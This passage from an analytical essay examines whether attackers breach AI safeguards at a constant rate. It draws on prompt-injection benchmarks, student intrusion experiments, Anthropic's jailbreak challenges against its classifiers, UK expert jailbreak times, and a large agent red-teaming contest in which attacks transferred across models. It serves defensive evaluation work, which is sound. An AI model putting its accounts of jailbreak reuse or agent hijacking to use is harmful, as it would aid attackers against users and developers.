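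Both cards also warn against relying on static benchmarks, because fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and cite Nasr and colleagues in support. Anthropic's results support this warning. On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, more than half of all single attempts succeeded. The scenarios differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

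The number of attempts may also understate the harm a low success rate allows in use. The Fable 5.1 card notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. If 0.1% of such emails work, and those work on almost every agent, a typical attacker hijacks no agents, while one in a thousand attackers hijacks nearly all thousand. These successes are far from independent, although the average is about one hijacked agent per attacker, as it would be if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success.

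### Newer models and other developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

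VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.8 card says that other developers do not break their prompt-injection results down by setting. Anthropic's cards still include rates by number of attempts for OpenAI's and Google's models, because Gray Swan runs its benchmark on those too. In July, the three versions of GPT-5.6 had attack success rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. In September, the most robust model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%.

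These comparisons favour Anthropic, which published them, but they are somewhat independent because Gray Swan did the testing. The test conditions also differed between developers. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection, which should put Claude at a disadvantage. The choice of attacks can help or hurt Claude, because models that contestants attacked directly while the set was being collected tend to do worse on it. Anthropic therefore marked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of those models, as not directly comparable in the July card, and left such models out in September.

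## Human attackers: red-team campaigns and intrusion experiments

A program such as Shade can attack a scenario 200 times and then start again from scratch. Human attackers keep what they have learned and do much of their work between attempts, so researchers often measure their effort in hours. The best evidence that people break through at a constant rate comes from the 1990s, when researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden let students attack a working computer system. Developers have since run much larger campaigns against AI safeguards, but these have produced too few successes to show whether the rate stays constant.

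### Students against a working system

Littlewood and Brocklehurst, who had called for experiments with "tame" attackers, ran a pilot with two Chalmers researchers. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson et al., 1993) describes the design. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and one shared file server, and other people kept using the network during the experiment. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with a particular interest in computers. They had ordinary user accounts and could physically access the workstations but not the server.

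To find out how much effort each breach took, the researchers asked the students to report on every attack before, during and after it, including the hours they spent. The system also logged their commands. The students had to work alone and avoid serious disruption. At first the researchers set no end date, because students who knew the deadline might have changed their behaviour as it approached.

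Thirteen students took part, and in seven weeks they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports. About two thirds of their methods were standard ones they seem to have known beforehand. All nine students who tried the most common method took control of a workstation, and seven then took control of the whole system. Four of the six who ran a password-guessing program reported success.

Almost half the reports came in the first few days, but the students also worked less after that. Their breaches per hour of work may have held steady, even though a weekly count would show a steep decline.

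### The three phases of an attack

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases:

- In the learning phase, they seldom succeed. A companion article, Jonsson and Olovsson's *Security intrusion process* (1997), puts any breach at this stage down to luck rather than deliberate action.
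- In the standard attack phase, their chance of success is considerably higher.
- In the innovative attack phase, it drops again.

Their data indicated that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution. Waiting times have this distribution when the hazard is constant. If breaches occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of waiting more than another t hours is

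e^(−λt),

however long the attacker has waited already. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that engineers might be able to use the traditional methods for modelling component failures.

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) report, based on Jonsson's experiments, that a team of two nonprofessional attackers needs about four hours per breach on average. They note that this could mean four hours for the team or four for each member. If the rate is constant, such a team has a 22% chance of a breach in the next hour, no matter how long ago its last breach was.

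This is the most direct evidence for a constant rate among human attackers, but it covers only the standard phase. Suppose an attacker averages 0.01 breaches an hour while learning, 0.25 while trying standard attacks, and 0.02 once he has to innovate. An observer who measured his rate in the standard phase would predict 25 breaches in the next 100 hours. If that phase had just ended, the correct prediction would be two. To forecast from the constant rate, the observer would need to know when the standard phase would end.

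The pilot suggests one reason why the rate might be steady in the standard phase. The most common method worked for everyone who tried it, so the timing of those breaches depended mainly on when each student tried it. A constant rate may therefore reflect how quickly students worked through known methods. Attackers facing an AI safeguard that already blocks the known attacks are closer to the innovative phase, which the exponential finding does not cover.

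McQueen and colleagues instead apply the constant rate to the wait until someone discovers a new weakness, citing research on operating systems that could not rule out a constant discovery rate. They assume that once an attacker has a working method, his hazard rises the longer he works, and that he succeeds within some maximum time. The rising hazard is an assumption, so it isn't evidence against Jonsson and Olovsson, but it shows that an average of a few hours per breach is compatible with very different hazards.

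### How far the students represent other attackers

*A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a student project in which participants began with no special security knowledge and usually worked 40 to 80 hours over about four weeks. Some wrote new tools, while others only looked for existing ones. The students differed in skill, although the researchers had tried to choose similar ones. In the pilot, one student had to look up the most common method in manuals and spent much longer on it than most of the others.

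If each student had a constant breach rate but the rates differed, the pooled waiting times would show a falling hazard. An exponential fit for the whole group therefore suggests that the students had similar rates, that their improvement offset the differences in their rates, or that there were too few breaches to tell. The first explanation would support a constant rate for individuals, but the second would count against it.

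Professional attackers may differ from students by much more than students differ from each other. McQueen and colleagues assume that a novice has 50 ready-made attack tools and an expert has 450, against a total of 9,447 known weaknesses. By their formula, if a component has 20 known weaknesses, the novice has a 10% chance of owning a tool that works and the expert has a 61% chance. They did not measure the expert's number of tools, so the example only illustrates how strongly skill could affect the rate.

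The Chalmers system was also easy to break into. It had the vendor's recommended configuration, and during the pilot its administrator took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker. Students faced no real penalty for being detected. Some were surprised and disappointed at how easily they took control of the server, and stopped participating once they had.

The measured hours are uncertain too. Some students reported only their time at the computer, leaving out planning, and several found it hard to divide their time between attacks they ran in parallel. Olovsson and colleagues considered the pilot data deficient for modelling and recommended improvements for later experiments. The division into phases may well apply to other attackers, but there is little reason to expect the same rates, or even a constant rate, against a system that is hard to breach.

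### Two campaigns against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden material, such as help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes two campaigns in which outsiders looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden requests. In the first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

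Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four participants or teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, Anthropic's partner in the challenge.

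The rule of three works for hours as well as attempts, so 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a constant rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. The 3,700 hours of the public challenge would produce 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average at that rate and 0.37 at a rate of one per 10,000 hours, so one success is unsurprising in either case.

If both campaigns had the same constant rate, whatever its value, and produced one success between them, the chance that it would fall in the second is 3,700/6,700, or 55%, so the result neither refutes nor confirms a constant rate. Even if all four participants who passed every level counted as successes, a looser standard than Anthropic applied to the first campaign, the chance that all four would fall in the second is 9%.

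A clear difference between the campaigns would also have been hard to interpret, because both the safeguard and the task had changed. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic's updated version refused far fewer. Participants in the public challenge faced two fewer questions, and an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

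### The timing of the successes

The completion dates in the public challenge seem to be better evidence of learning. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been 0.7%.

But passing eight levels takes time even at a constant rate. If every participant passed an average of three levels a week, at a constant rate, about 1.2% of them, or four out of 339, would pass all eight within the week, but fewer than 0.2% would do so within five days. Given four finishers, there is a 54% chance that all of them would finish in the last two days. The late successes are therefore what we would expect even if no participant improved.

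Effort per day may also have changed. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which could have attracted more skilled participants or persuaded others to continue. To detect learning, an evaluator would need to know how many hours each participant had spent on each level, and whether later levels took less time than equally hard earlier ones.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer system that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The paper on the system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, specifies that no attack drew answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to an undefended model's.

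| Campaign | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 | 0 | one per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | about 3,700 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| 2026 successor | over 1,700 | 0 | one per 570 hours |

The successor has the weakest bound because its testers spent the fewest hours. If its true rate were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as observed in the public challenge, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. They would need about 11,000 hours without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

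The evidence of improvement is better for partial successes, which are more common. Anthropic found that judging requests and answers together cut successful attempts by human testers by more than half. It also reports a rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest of any system it has tested, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. The 95% upper bound is 0.024 per thousand, almost five times as high, and even that bound assumes independent attempts.

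A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker than it appears. Some jailbreaking methods reduced the model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Anthropic cautions that the loss varied with the method, so attackers may find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What hours leave out

All these bounds assume that every hour of attacking is equally likely to succeed. In the first campaign, the average participant spent about 16 hours. Suppose only ten of the 183 were capable of finding a universal jailbreak, and each would find one per 200 hours on average. Together they would have spent about 164 hours, with a 44% chance that none of them succeeded. The bound of one per 1,000 hours applies to the group as a whole, and the corresponding bound for the ten capable participants alone would be one per 55 hours.

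A developer would need the second figure to forecast what a determined expert could do, but she can't calculate it without knowing which participants were capable. More hours from the other 173 would lower the bound for the group without adding any information about the experts.

The recorded hours are also incomplete. Anthropic's chart for the public challenge shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also the total number of participants, so people who tried that question and failed are probably missing, and their hours may be too. Anthropic estimated the first campaign's hours from query times, which leaves out thinking and practice elsewhere, much as some of the Chalmers students left out planning.

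Measuring effort in hours also leaves out how fast people work. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 81 interactions an hour, and testers of the successor about 116. If two safeguards were bypassed the same number of times, one could look more secure per attempt but less secure per hour.

Cooperation makes the hours still harder to compare. If one participant tells others about a promising approach, the others can achieve more in their next hour than in their last, although the recorded effort is the same. The Chalmers researchers told their students to work alone, but comments in the reports suggested that some got ideas from others. Most of the students the researchers consulted would have preferred small groups, partly because they expected to work more efficiently. In Anthropic's public challenge, a team of two found the universal jailbreak.

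### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

Government specialists have broken some systems in far less time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of leading AI systems since November 2023. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

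In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. The time depends heavily on the request. In one comparison, getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. The time also varies by developer, and Davies estimates a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models.

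At a constant rate of one success per seven hours, 3,000 hours of work would produce more than 400 universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's first campaign produced none in that time. The systems and the standards for success differed, so this comparison doesn't measure how much better the government's experts are. But it is a good reason not to apply one group of attackers' hourly success rate to another group.

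These times can't show whether an expert's success rate is constant. As with the automated campaigns against the chatbot's secrets, testing that would require many searches from a fresh start and a count of how many succeed early. If the rate were constant and searches took seven hours on average, one in ten would succeed within 45 minutes.

### Reuse after the first success

The time an attacker takes to find a universal jailbreak is a poor guide to his future success once he has it. Suppose he spends seven hours finding one and then needs a minute for each forbidden request. A thousand requests would take him about 24 hours in all, compared with 7,000 hours if each request needed a new seven-hour search.

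A universal jailbreak can get answers to all eight questions because it exploits the same weakness each time, so success on one question makes success on the others more likely. In an automated test of the updated Constitutional Classifiers, 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded. If the eight questions were independent attempts, each with that chance of success, the chance of getting all eight answers would be about one in 70 billion. The participants who used several separate jailbreaks could reuse less of what they had found.

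*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest run by Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules, for example by leaking another patient's medical records. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and broke every model repeatedly, succeeding more than 62,000 times in total, or on about 3.4% of attempts.

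The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and used them on 19 models. With a single attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models failed in nearly all of them. The rate for a single attack was roughly 6 to 17 times the average in the contest. Selection explains part of the increase, since the researchers kept only attacks that had worked, up to five for each combination of model and scenario. But the attacks also worked well on two models that had not been in the contest.

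Some attacks needed very little adaptation. One template, with only the forbidden task changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones. An attacker with a collection of such attacks can begin with a high chance of success against a model they have never seen.

This affects how to read the contest's success rates. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after participants had had weeks to practise and collect working attacks, whereas the models present from the start had also faced everyone's first attempts. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the success rate measured against o3. The overall rate of 3.4% doesn't describe either the early or the late part of the contest well. It also pools participants of different skill and scenarios that the organizers added in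 four weekly waves, so it can't show how quickly any one person improved.

Developers can limit reuse of a jailbreak by fixing the weakness it exploits. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge, but notes that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and update the classifiers when it discovers a vulnerability. Suppose attackers together spend 100 hours a day on a safeguard and find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours, or every 37 days on average. If the developer closes each one within a day, and attackers then have to start again, a working jailbreak exists about 3% of the time. At the same rate of discovery, if closing each one takes 30 days, a working jailbreak exists about 45% of the time.
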